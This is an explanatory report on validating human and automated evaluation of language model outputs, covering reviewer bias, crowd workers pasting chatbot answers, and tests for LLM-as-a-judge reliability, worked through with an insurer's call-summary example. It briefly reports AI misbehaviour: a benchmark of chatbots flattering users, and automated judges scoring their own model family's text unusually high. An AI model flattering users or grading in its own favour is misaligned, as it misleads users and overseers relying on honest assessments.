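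For Chinese to English, the professionals' rankings correlated negatively with the original rankings, which came from crowd workers. The crowd had ranked one human translation last out of nine, but the professionals ranked it second out of ten, behind only another human translation. They ranked the crowd's second-place system ninth.

However, the two groups had worked differently. The crowd workers gave overall scores and compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese original. The researchers therefore also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. For English to German, the crowd could barely tell the ten translations apart. Their average scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

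One of the German texts was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. An insurer's untrained reviewer might likewise favour summaries that repeat the caller's words.

The researchers treated the professionals' error marks as the correct answer, which would be circular if nothing else supported them. But most of the automatic metrics they tested agreed more closely with the professionals than with the original competition scores, and many predicted the professionals' ranking better than the competition scores did.

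*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowds tested older, weaker translation software and might not apply to better output. Anyone can see that a garbled sentence is bad, but Reiter notes that current language models nearly always write fluently, and that their remaining problems are mostly inaccuracies, omissions and text that doesn't suit the situation. This is one reason he prefers expert annotation to crowd ratings.

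### Polished wording and professional knowledge

Readers who can't check a claim may judge it by how well it is written. In an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's university department, reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which suggests that medical knowledge and clinical practice both help.

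Professional training doesn't always protect a reviewer from misjudging a model's output. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them separate good advice from bad. The clinicians were making diagnoses rather than evaluating a product, but a reviewer also has to decide whether to believe what a model has written.

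In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested laypeople on written answers to 150 medical questions from an online health service. Four physicians first judged the accuracy of an early language model's answers. Laypeople then rated some of these answers and some by the service's doctors, without knowing who had written which. They found the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they would be likely to follow them.

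Differences in polish might explain this result, since participants found the model's answers easier to understand and at least one of the published doctors' answers is full of typing errors. Length doesn't explain it, because the answers were of similar length. "Low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so some of those answers may have been doubtful rather than inaccurate.

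People without legal training respond to legal advice in much the same way. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. One question concerned a neighbour who seemed about to demolish his house without permission. The lawyer cited the general requirement for planning permission, while the model cited a rule about conservation areas, though the question hadn't mentioned one. A layperson would struggle to know whether that mattered.

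Non-experts can do much better when given the correct answer. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers marked a model's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect, using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, and the paper argues that this material made reliable marking possible even without specialised legal expertise. High agreement doesn't prove that a lawyer would have given the same marks, but it suggests that a company could have experts write the answers and less specialised staff compare outputs with them.

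The insurer could have a trained reviewer with no claims experience check whether the caller said "Monday". But it needs a claims handler, or a rule written by one, to decide whether a missing detail could change the outcome of a claim.

### What experts miss

Experts' knowledge helps them catch errors, but their reviewing habits can leave other errors unchecked. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten domain experts testing a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, and one noticed that an answer had combined two states that can't occur together, which an outsider could easily have missed. But only one expert set out to check whether the citations were correct, and the others found wrong citations only by accident.

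A single expert can also overlook ordinary mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how a set of cancer research papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of them, but it also found three that the evaluator had missed. Some of the other models reported errors that didn't exist, so a person would still have to check their findings. When several experts listed the papers' limitations, they mostly named different, complementary ones. A second expert may therefore find problems that the first would not have looked for.

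Experts could also reject a style that users prefer. A lawyer may want every qualification in an answer, while a client wants to know what to do next. Laypeople in Shekar and colleagues' study found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. A physician checking only for accuracy would have no reason to record that. But experts aren't always stricter about style. In Freitag and colleagues' study, professionals accepted the free German translation that the crowd marked down.

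Experts may also overrate a product if they only see it handle clearly presented problems. Reiter cites a 2026 study in which language models answered health questions well when given a written description of the case, or when another model played the patient. The models did much worse with real people, who often explained their problems confusingly.

These are good reasons to involve users, but not to let their preferences settle questions of fact. A company can ask experts whether an answer is correct and complete, ask users whether they understood it and could act on it, and report the two results separately. If an expert's only objection is to the style, she can record that in a comment without failing the output.

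At the insurer, claims handlers are both experts and users. A handler can judge from the summary alone whether it is useful, but she has to listen to the call to check its accuracy and discover that it gives the wrong day.

### Expectations

People's opinion of a product also depends on what they hear about it beforehand. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 162 people recruited through Prolific. Each person used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before using it, they saw a web page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

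The participants rated the model before and after using it to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Before using it, they gave it an average of 4.21 out of 5 for expected usefulness and ease of use if the page had oversold it, and 3.96 if the page had undersold it. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. These are moderate effects, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores) of 0.43 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.66 for intelligence.

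After three tasks, both groups' opinions had become more realistic, but they still differed. The two d values are for ratings made before use, so they don't measure how much of the effect remained. The quality of people's finished work depended on the model they had actually used, and the description had no statistically significant effect.

Changes in people's ratings were associated with whether the model had met their expectations, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales. The coefficients for the quality of their work were close to zero, at -0.01 and 0.11. However, GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Random error in the scores would make any link between quality and ratings look weaker, so the contrast is less certain than it looks. The scores could still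 separate strong models from weak ones.

If the insurer announces a new version of its assistant as a breakthrough and the handlers' satisfaction then falls, the new version may be worse, or it may have fallen short of the announcement. The effect is probably smaller when reviewers check dates against a recording, since they have less room for general impressions, but Morabito and colleagues didn't test such tasks.

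### Suggested labels

A company might expect to save effort by having a model label each output first and asking people to correct the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from conversations about vaccination and community life. Some worked unaided, and others saw a model's suggestions.

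In the main comparison, five workers labeled each of 200 excerpts, and the majority's choice determined the labels. Without help, the workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see its suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. With the suggestions, they were more confident but no faster.

The researchers then used the workers' labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of workers who had labelled the excerpts on their own, and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. The model's labels were the same in both cases. It seemed to improve because the second group had copied many of its answers.

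Some of the extra labels may have been right, because a suggestion can remind someone of a theme she overlooked. These themes are matters of interpretation, so the experiment can't settle which labels were better. It does show that labels people make with a model's help aren't an independent check on that model. Such labels would also make reviewers seem more reliable. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they worked without its help, but on 38% when they saw the suggestions already highlighted.

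Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference, so a warning isn't enough. The reviewer should make her own decision before she sees the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, followed this order. An expert then reviewed the cases where people and the model disagreed. In some of them the annotators had missed something, such as that a person who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably a vegetarian.

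The skin diagnosis study supports the same order. Columbia DBMI reports that participants, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. The insurer can therefore still use an automated judge to find errors its reviewers missed, as long as it first saves the reviewers' original marks.

### Order, length and fatigue

Reviewers may also favour whichever text they read first, prefer longer answers regardless of content, or grow careless as the day goes on. The evidence for these effects is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that differing tastes in length contributed to many of the disagreements they examined, but this doesn't establish a general bias towards long answers. A team can test for that bias by checking whether reviewers prefer the longer output more often in pairs that experts consider equally accurate.

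Freitag and colleagues gave each professional a different random order, which guards against order effects but doesn't measure how large they would otherwise have been.

Fatigue plausibly leads to reviewing errors too. Some of Popp and colleagues' participants began to skim, but reports from a few people don't show how quickly accuracy declines.

### Reviewers who use chatbots

A crowd worker can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that this would undermine the use of crowds to check language models, because one model's output would serve as the human standard for judging another.

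*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants on Prolific between May and July 2025. The researchers looked for people who had pasted text or had typed far too little to produce their answers. About 9% gave answers consistent with help from AI or another person, despite measures to deter this. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap, so a company that kept only its best-performing workers could favour those who cheat.

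Other estimates range from under 1% to nearly half. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't examine. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* reports that a team at the Max Planck Institute found that nearly half of respondents copied and pasted answers.

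These studies measured partly different behaviour. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes people who use a model for part of a task, such as translation or wording, from those who let an AI agent complete the whole study. Prolific tested its detector on entire surveys completed by chatbots, so its low figure is weaker evidence about people who paste in a single answer. Copied text also doesn't always come from a chatbot. None of the figures is a good estimate for reviewers of language model products, because the studies covered surveys and behavioural research.

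A company that uses crowd workers should assume that some will consult a chatbot. For the insurer, this would also be a privacy problem, since a worker might paste a customer's account of an injury into an outside service.

### Checking the reviewers

A qualification test should resemble the real work. High approval ratings didn't prevent the failures at trivago, and Morabito and colleagues had to replace ten participants even though they accepted only people with approval rates of at least 98%.

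The insurer could give each candidate 20 summaries, ten of which contain one realistic error each, and require her to find at least eight of the errors. Someone who catches 90% of errors would pass about 93% of the time, and someone who catches half would pass only about 5% of the time. The test is worse at screening out middling reviewers, since someone who catches 70% would still pass about 38% of the time. A candidate's results on the ten correct summaries matter too, because someone who rejected every summary would find every error.

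Hidden test items can catch careless reviewers during the review itself, but they can miss other problems. Schroeder and colleagues included questions to check whether workers understood the task. Workers who saw suggestions failed these questions no more often than workers who didn't, although the suggestions had changed their labels a great deal. At trivago, two of the three models tested passed the attention check that most workers failed, so a worker who handed the task to a chatbot might have looked like one of the best reviewers. Subtle errors from the company's own product make better test items than obvious ones, such as placing a Dubai hotel on the Hudson.

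Keystroke records can expose pasted text, but they are no help in checking a reviewer who only clicks "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The insurer has some typing to examine because it requires reviewers to write a sentence explaining each rejection. It would learn more by having reviewers work on a company system that doesn't let them copy text out.

Morabito and colleagues recommend blinding for any evaluation that relies on users' judgement. Blinding may matter for experts too, since Shekar and colleagues found that experts rated the model's medical answers higher when they didn't know the source. As in GDPval, though, the text can still give the source away. Participants in the legal study could tell the model's advice from the lawyers' more often than chance, while laypeople in Shekar and colleagues' study guessed the source of medical answers correctly only 50% to 53% of the time, which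 is about chance.

The instructions should also require reviewers to check sources, since nine of the ten experts who tested the research system didn't set out to check its citations. The insurer could have reviewers note the time at which the recording contradicts a summary. If a reviewer thinks a summary includes something the caller never said, there is no time to note, so a second person should search the call before the rejection counts. These checks take longer, but they would probably have removed many of the false marks at trivago.

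Limits on session length are sensible, but none of these studies compared short sessions with long ones. Each trivago worker judged only ten highlights and most still failed, so a short session doesn't guarantee attention. The insurer could measure fatigue by planting ten known errors in the first hour of a day's review and ten in the last. If a reviewer catches nine of the early errors and six of the late ones, the difference could be chance, but the same pattern over several days would be a good reason to shorten the sessions.

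## How is an automated metric checked against human judgement before it is relied on?

An automated judge needs a qualification test, just as a human reviewer does. The insurer can run its judge on summaries that people have already labelled and check how closely its labels match theirs. These labelled summaries are called a validation set, which works equally well for checking word-overlap scores or any other automated metric.

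The set should contain real outputs, because a judge that catches errors written for a test may miss the ones the assistant makes. People should label the outputs before they see the judge's verdicts, since reviewers tend to copy a model's suggestions. The insurer's 200 summaries meet both conditions. After the claims manager settled the disputed labels, 175 summaries were labelled acceptable and 25 unacceptable.

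### Holding labels back and setting a pass mark

Engineers usually rewrite a judge's prompt several times until its verdicts look right. If they then test the judge on the summaries they used for tuning, they will overestimate its reliability, because the prompt may fit the peculiarities of those summaries. They need a separate set that nobody has used for tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team at the bank Wells Fargo, describe a typical arrangement in *Who Judges the Judge?*. They trained software to predict which of ten judges would be reliable on a given text. They used 60% of their expert-rated texts for training and 20% for choosing the settings, and kept the last 20% for the final test.

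The same split would leave the insurer with 40 test summaries, only about five of them unacceptable, which is far too few to measure how many errors the judge misses. But if its reviewers worked out their criteria on an earlier sample, someone can re-mark that sample under the final rubric and engineers can then tune the prompt on it. This leaves all 200 summaries for the test.

The insurer should also set the pass mark before it sees any results, because a team that has seen a catch rate of 52% may persuade itself that 50% is enough. It might require the judge to catch at least 80% of the unacceptable summaries and reject at most 5% of the acceptable ones. The right figures depend on how the judge is used. A lower catch rate is acceptable if the judge only determines which summaries people read first than if its approval sends a summary straight to the claims handlers.

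### High agreement and missed errors

Suppose the judge passes 168 of the 175 acceptable summaries and 12 of the 25 unacceptable ones, rejecting the other 13. It agrees with the final labels on 168 + 13 = 181 of the 200 summaries, or 90.5%. A judge that passed every summary would agree on 87.5%, only 3 percentage points less.

| | Unacceptable summaries caught (of 25) | Acceptable summaries wrongly rejected (of 175) | Agreement with final labels |
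|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 18 | 7 | 93% |
| Second reviewer | 17 | 8 | 92% |
| Automated judge | 13 | 7 | 90.5% |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 87.5% |

The judge passes 90% of the summaries and people accept 87.5%, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125, or 80%, of them. Kappa is (0.905 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.53. The rates for each class are easier to act on. The judge passes 96% of the acceptable summaries but catches only 52% of the unacceptable ones, which is below the insurer's pass mark of 80%. With only 25 unacceptable summaries, its true catch rate could be from about 34% to 70%, but even the top of that range is below the pass mark.

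Both human reviewers caught more than the judge did. The table favours them somewhat, because the final labels come partly from their own marks.

The judge's overall pass rate is also misleading. The judge passed 180 of the 200 summaries (90%), while people passed 175 (87.5%). If release required 90% of summaries to be acceptable, the assistant would qualify on the judge's figures but not on the human labels. The two pass rates are this close only because the 12 bad summaries that the judge passed and the seven good ones that it rejected partly cancel out. Statistical methods can correct a pass rate using a small number of human labels, but they can't identify which summaries the judge got wrong.

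The proportion of bad summaries will change as the product does. Suppose a later version of the assistant gets only 5% of its summaries wrong and the judge's error rates on good and bad summaries stay the same. Out of 1,000 summaries, the judge would catch 26 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly reject 38 of the 950 good ones. Only 41% of its rejections would be right, compared with 65% (13 out of 20) in the original sample. People who check the rejections might then start to dismiss them.

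### Inspecting the disagreements

The judge's results differ from the final labels on 19 summaries, and someone who knows insurance claims should listen to all 19 calls. Eight of the 12 missed errors might be dates that were already wrong in the transcript. If the judge is given only the transcript, rewording its prompt won't help, and the insurer has to improve the transcription or give the judge the recording.

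The seven acceptable summaries that the judge rejected deserve equal attention, because there are probably some errors that both reviewers missed. If two of the seven turn out to be bad, the judge has caught 15 of 27 bad summaries. However, correcting labels only where the judge and reviewers disagree makes the judge look better than it is, because bad summaries that they all missed stay labelled as acceptable. The insurer should therefore also recheck a random sample of the summaries on which the judge and reviewers agreed.

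Missed errors may also cluster in certain kinds of text. The Wells Fargo software picks judges for each text based on features such as length and complexity. Li and colleagues at Wells Fargo report that the resulting scores correlated better with experts' scores than any single judge's did. The insurer could apply the same idea more simply by checking whether its judge does worse on long calls and, if so, sending those calls to people.

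### Repeating the check

A validation result applies to one combination of model, prompt and rubric. For example, people and three automated judges labelled the same 180 replies for *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, such as flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Agreement with the people, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4, while agreement between two people was 0.73. A company that validated Claude Opus 4.6 as its judge and later switched to GPT-5.4 could not rely on the earlier result.

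The insurer should rerun the check whenever it changes the judge or the rubric. If it rents the judge from a provider, it should also rerun the check on a schedule, in case the provider updates the model without notice. When the assistant is updated, the validation set needs summaries from the new version, which may make mistakes that the old one never made.

### Judging single outputs and ranking systems

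A judge can be unreliable on single outputs and still rank systems well, because many of its mistakes cancel out over hundreds of outputs. Huang and colleagues ranked 26 models on their benchmark with Claude as the judge. Replacing Claude with either of the other judges barely changed the order (the rank correlation was at least 0.96), even though GPT-5.4 agreed with people much less than Claude did.

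The models were fairly easy to rank because their failure rates ranged from 14% to 67%. The judges were also compared only with each other, so a bias that all three shared wouldn't have shown up.

Suppose the insurer compares version A of its assistant, which gets 12.5% of summaries wrong, with version B, which gets 25% wrong. A judge that catches 52% of bad summaries and wrongly rejects 4% of good ones will reject 10% of A's summaries and 16% of B's. It understates the difference but ranks the versions correctly. This example assumes the judge catches the same share of bad summaries from both versions. If B's errors are mostly wrong dates and the judge catches only 20% of B's bad summaries, it will reject 8% of B's summaries and rank B above A.

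A team that uses an automated judge to choose between versions of a system should validate the judge on outputs from each version. If the team wants to block individual bad summaries, the judge needs to catch a large share of them, however well it ranks systems.

Correlation can also be high when a judge is wrong about individual outputs, because a constant gap between the judge's scores and people's doesn't lower it. A correlation such as trivago's for word overlap also doesn't show how many faulty highlights the metric would catch.

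*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, tested 54 language model judges in two steps. Three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judges did the same task. In the first step, 36 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. The second step used kappa, a measure of agreement, to compare how well each judge agreed with the annotators and how well the annotators agreed with one another, which averaged 0.80. Of the 36 judges, 27 passed this step, with 23 within one standard deviation of the human average and four above that range. The other nine, including GPT-4o, gave scores that tended to rise and fall with the annotators' scores but didn't match them closely enough to pass.

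The exact number of passes shouldn't carry much weight. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and the researchers recalculated the comparison for each judge, so one judge passed with a kappa of 0.753 and another failed with 0.754. The insurer's task is also harder, because its judge has no reference summary to compare with.

### The alternative annotator test

A catch rate of 52% is plainly too low for the insurer, but many results are less clear-cut, and human reviewers make mistakes too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed comparing the judge directly with the people it might replace, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recommend at least three people who have labelled the same outputs, and find that 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough. The insurer would have to add a third reviewer. It would then follow these steps:

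1. Leave one reviewer out. For each summary, check how many of the remaining reviewers gave the same label as she did, and how many gave the same label as the judge. Whoever has more matches did better on that summary, and equal numbers are a tie.
2. Calculate the share of summaries on which the judge did at least as well as she did, and the share on which she did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
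3. Subtract a margin, ε, from her share, because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the reviewers are experts, 0.15 if they are trained non-experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. Use a statistical test to check that the judge's share exceeds her reduced share by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for each of the other reviewers, and correct for having run several tests. The winning rate is the share of reviewers whom the judge beats in this way. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

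Suppose the judge and the first reviewer tie on 88 of 100 summaries, she does better on eight, and the judge does better on four. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 92% and hers is 96%. The margin is subtracted from her share, so with a margin of 0.2 the judge has to beat 76%, and it does so easily. With a margin of 0.1, the result is too uncertain to count as a win, and with no margin the judge loses. The margin is therefore a business decision about how much quality to give up for a lower cost, and the insurer should choose it before the test.

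Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results varied a good deal between criteria. When models rated photographs of skin lesions, all of them passed on colour but struggled with symmetry and borders. The insurer should therefore test its judge separately on each criterion, including dates and injuries.

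Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Adding four labelled examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on machine-written summaries from 0 to 0.77, but the same kind of change lowered GPT-4o's from 0.55 to 0.03 when it assessed emotional support for young people.

### How a bad judge can pass

When bad outputs are rare, the basic version of the test can pass a judge that catches none of them. If all three reviewers reject the same 12 summaries out of 100 and the judge approves everything, the judge ties with each reviewer on 88 summaries and does worse on 12. It therefore does at least as well as each reviewer on 88% of the summaries, while each reviewer does at least as well as the judge on 100%. The margin of 0.2 for experts lowers the score the judge has to beat to 80%, so it passes.

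Calderon and colleagues describe a similar case in their data. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed on that criterion while more capable models failed. The remedy is to give rare labels more weight. If the 12 rejected summaries together count as much as the 88 accepted ones, the judge that accepts every summary gets a share of 50% against the reviewers' 100%, and fails.

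Careless reviewers cause a different problem, because a mediocre judge can then match the remaining reviewers as well as any of them does. A judge could easily have outperformed the crowd workers at trivago, three-quarters of whom failed the attention checks. Calderon and colleagues advise teams to report how much their reviewers agree and, if agreement is low, to use a margin below 0.1 and label more outputs. The insurer should follow that advice, since its two reviewers had a kappa of only 0.31.

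A company with one trusted expert can use another version of the test. The insurer could treat the claims manager's labels as correct and check whether the judge or a less experienced reviewer comes closer to them. The comparison still depends on choosing a competent reviewer.

### Testing without a shared group of reviewers

In large projects, different people usually label different outputs, so no group of three has labelled everything. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes the requirement for such a group. Its method, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human labels for each output, but it doesn't matter who provided them.

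The software draws a random sample of outputs, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, then replaces one label per output with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times (300 in the researchers' experiments). The judge passes if the loss of agreement stays within a margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. By default, the margin is a 10% increase in disagreement (1 minus alpha). If the insurer's reviewers had an alpha of 0.32, disagreement would be 0.68, so alpha could fall to about 0.25.

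Omar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they controlled whether the judge was better or worse than the people. The method accepted 88% of the better judges with 100 outputs and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the worse ones. Tasks with only two labels, like the insurer's, need more outputs.

They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of up to five prompting techniques for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure is probably optimistic, because a judge with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck. A company that chooses its prompt this way should confirm the result on outputs it did not use to make the choice.

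Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed the test on sentiment in restaurant reviews. On the Loneliness dataset, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of their labels with the best judge's lowered it to 0.61. For ratings of machine-written summaries, the closest of these tasks to the insurer's, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, a larger drop than the margin allows. Newer models may well pass more often, but a good result on restaurant reviews would still be weak evidence that a judge can rate insurance calls.

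Because the margin grows with human disagreement, the test becomes too lenient when people barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with people, such as a wrong date they all took from the same faulty transcript.

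### A judge for law exams

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) used the original alternative annotator test for *LEXAM*, a benchmark based on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich. Two of them, both with doctoral-level legal training, wrote the judge's prompt and revised it in a pilot, partly to decide how heavily to penalise different mistakes. The judge consists of three models that separately score each answer against a professor's reference answer, and the final score is the lowest of the three.

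Three legal experts then independently scored 50 randomly chosen answers from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the judge with each expert in turn, checking whose score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. They set the margin to zero, so the judge got no credit for being cheaper. The judge was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, which gave it a winning rate of 1.00.

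The experts differed by almost two points on average, and their weighted kappa was only 0.49. When experts disagree this much, a judge can do well partly by avoiding extreme scores, since an expert who gives a 2 or a 9 will often be far from her colleagues' average. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical labels, a judge that always gave the average of all the experts' scores would never do worse than any of them in this test. Fan and colleagues also appear to have compared several judges on the same 50 answers before choosing one, so a second sample would have made the result more convincing. Still, the validation is much more thorough than usual, and it shows what a company could do with three experts and 50 outputs.

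### Order, length and family

A judge's mistakes may follow a pattern that favours one system over another. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that judges tend to prefer longer answers and options that come later in a list. The same research found that they give unusually high scores to text from the same model as the judge, and may value fluent style above factual accuracy. A company has to measure how strong these tendencies are in a particular judge.

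A team can check whether an automated judge is affected by the order of the texts by running every comparison twice, with the texts swapped, and counting how often the verdict changes. Judge's Verdict had its judges score each answer twice, with the answer and the reference in opposite orders, and averaged the two scores. Averaging reduces the bias, but it can hide how often a judge's scores change when the order is swapped.

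To test for length bias, the insurer could take 20 summaries that the judge has correctly rejected and add accurate but unnecessary details, leaving the original errors in place. If the judge then passes several of them, it probably favours longer summaries.

A judge may favour the assistant's summaries if both run on models from the same provider. To check for this, the insurer could have two judges from different providers assess summaries from both providers' models, then compare the verdicts with human labels. If a judge misses errors mainly in summaries from its own model family, it is biased rather than generally weak. Partly because of this risk, Fan and colleagues used three models from different companies for their judge. They took the lowest of the three scores, so a model that overrates its own answers can't raise the result. The lowest of three imperfect scores will usually be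 too low, so a company that copies this design should set its cut-off using scores produced the same way.

### The grading scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the choice of scale affects agreement between model judges and people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Across all the items, agreement between the students and the models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale. Both groups could give fractional scores, so the difference can't be due to the number of available scores.

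The best scale varied between benchmarks, and 25 items per benchmark is a small sample. The study also found that when the same model scored the same texts on different scales, its scores were consistent for fairly objective tasks but much less so for the quality of summaries and open-ended chatbot answers. A judge validated on a scale of 0 to 5 therefore needs a new check before a team uses it with 0 to 100. The study didn't include a simple pass or fail, so it doesn't show whether the insurer should replace its two labels with a scale.

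The researchers also found that average scores were highly reliable among people and among models, but the two groups agreed less well with each other. If three model judges give the same verdict, a company still has little evidence about whether people would agree.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Some cases have no single correct label, such as a summary that mentions an injury only by implication. Counting the judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority would penalise it for reasonable verdicts in these cases. The insurer could let reviewers mark them as open to either verdict and report the judge's results on them separately.

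Disagreement about tone or offensiveness may reflect differences between groups of people. Omar and colleagues examined conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four judges, each with its best prompt, passed when the researchers pooled everyone's labels, but only Gemma-3-12B passed within every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Omar and colleagues suggest a further version for projects that want to preserve differences of opinion. It rejects a judge that lowers agreement too much, and also one that raises it too much, since the latter could mask real variation. This version would make no sense for checking dates, because the insurer would welcome a judge that made its reviewers' labels more consistent and accurate.

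### Is human agreement the right target?

Strong results support letting judges replace people on tasks the judges have passed. In Huang and colleagues' first check, with 90 replies, the judge's kappa with people was 0.71, against 0.76 between people. In 49 of the 71 cases where judges passed AltRA-Test with the standard prompt, replacing a person's label with the judge's increased agreement. Perhaps the best evidence comes from photographs whose true labels Omar and colleagues knew. People identified the objects correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

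The opposing argument is that agreement with people is the wrong target where people are often mistaken. Anyone who validated automatic metrics against the crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues' translation study would have marked many metrics down for agreeing with the professionals. In Judge's Verdict, four judges agreed with people unusually well, but Han and colleagues can't tell whether these judges recognise correct answers more reliably than individual people do or overlook subtleties that give people good reason to disagree.

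The results on photographs don't settle this, because a test based on human labels should work well when 94% of them are correct. There is much less evidence for tasks where most reviewers miss the same errors. Agreement with suitable reviewers is a sensible target for tone, but two reviewers can agree about a date or an injury and both be wrong.

The insurer could plant one known error in each of 50 good summaries, mix them with unaltered ones, and give them all to both its reviewers and its automated judge. If the judge found 40 of the errors and each reviewer found 30, and the judge rejected no more of the unaltered summaries than the reviewers did, its disagreement with them would not be a reason to reject it. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the insurer should still check the judge's verdicts on real summaries against the recordings.

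## How many outputs need human review, and what does it cost?

A company needs human labels before it can rely on an automated judge, and more to measure the assistant itself. Practitioners already find manual testing labour-intensive, so the company needs to know how many labels its decision requires and what they will cost.

### What reviewers cost

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) published a full budget for expert review in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. They studied whether chatbots used for mental-health support take over thinking that users should do for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote a rubric, and graduate students in psychology applied it to the chatbots' replies.

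| Stage | Hours | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the manual and calibrate it | 40 | $2,500 | $62.50 |
| Reviewers train and attend workshops | 15 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Reviewers annotate the replies | 163 | $6,528 | $40 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 | $48 |

The work produced 5,324 ratings at just under $2 each. About 38% of the money went to preparation. If the team used the same rubric and reviewers again, each new rating would cost about $1.33. In the main phase, a rating took two minutes on average, which is quick given that reviewers had to read a reply of up to 300 words, score it on 15 points and highlight it.

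For *RAVEL*, a study of how well models write, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 36 people with expertise in writing $10 for each set of nine ratings, or about $1.11 per rating. Two people scored each text, with a kappa of 0.71. Hourly pay can't be determined from the price per set. It would have been $10 for someone who rated nine texts in an hour and $5 for someone who took two hours.

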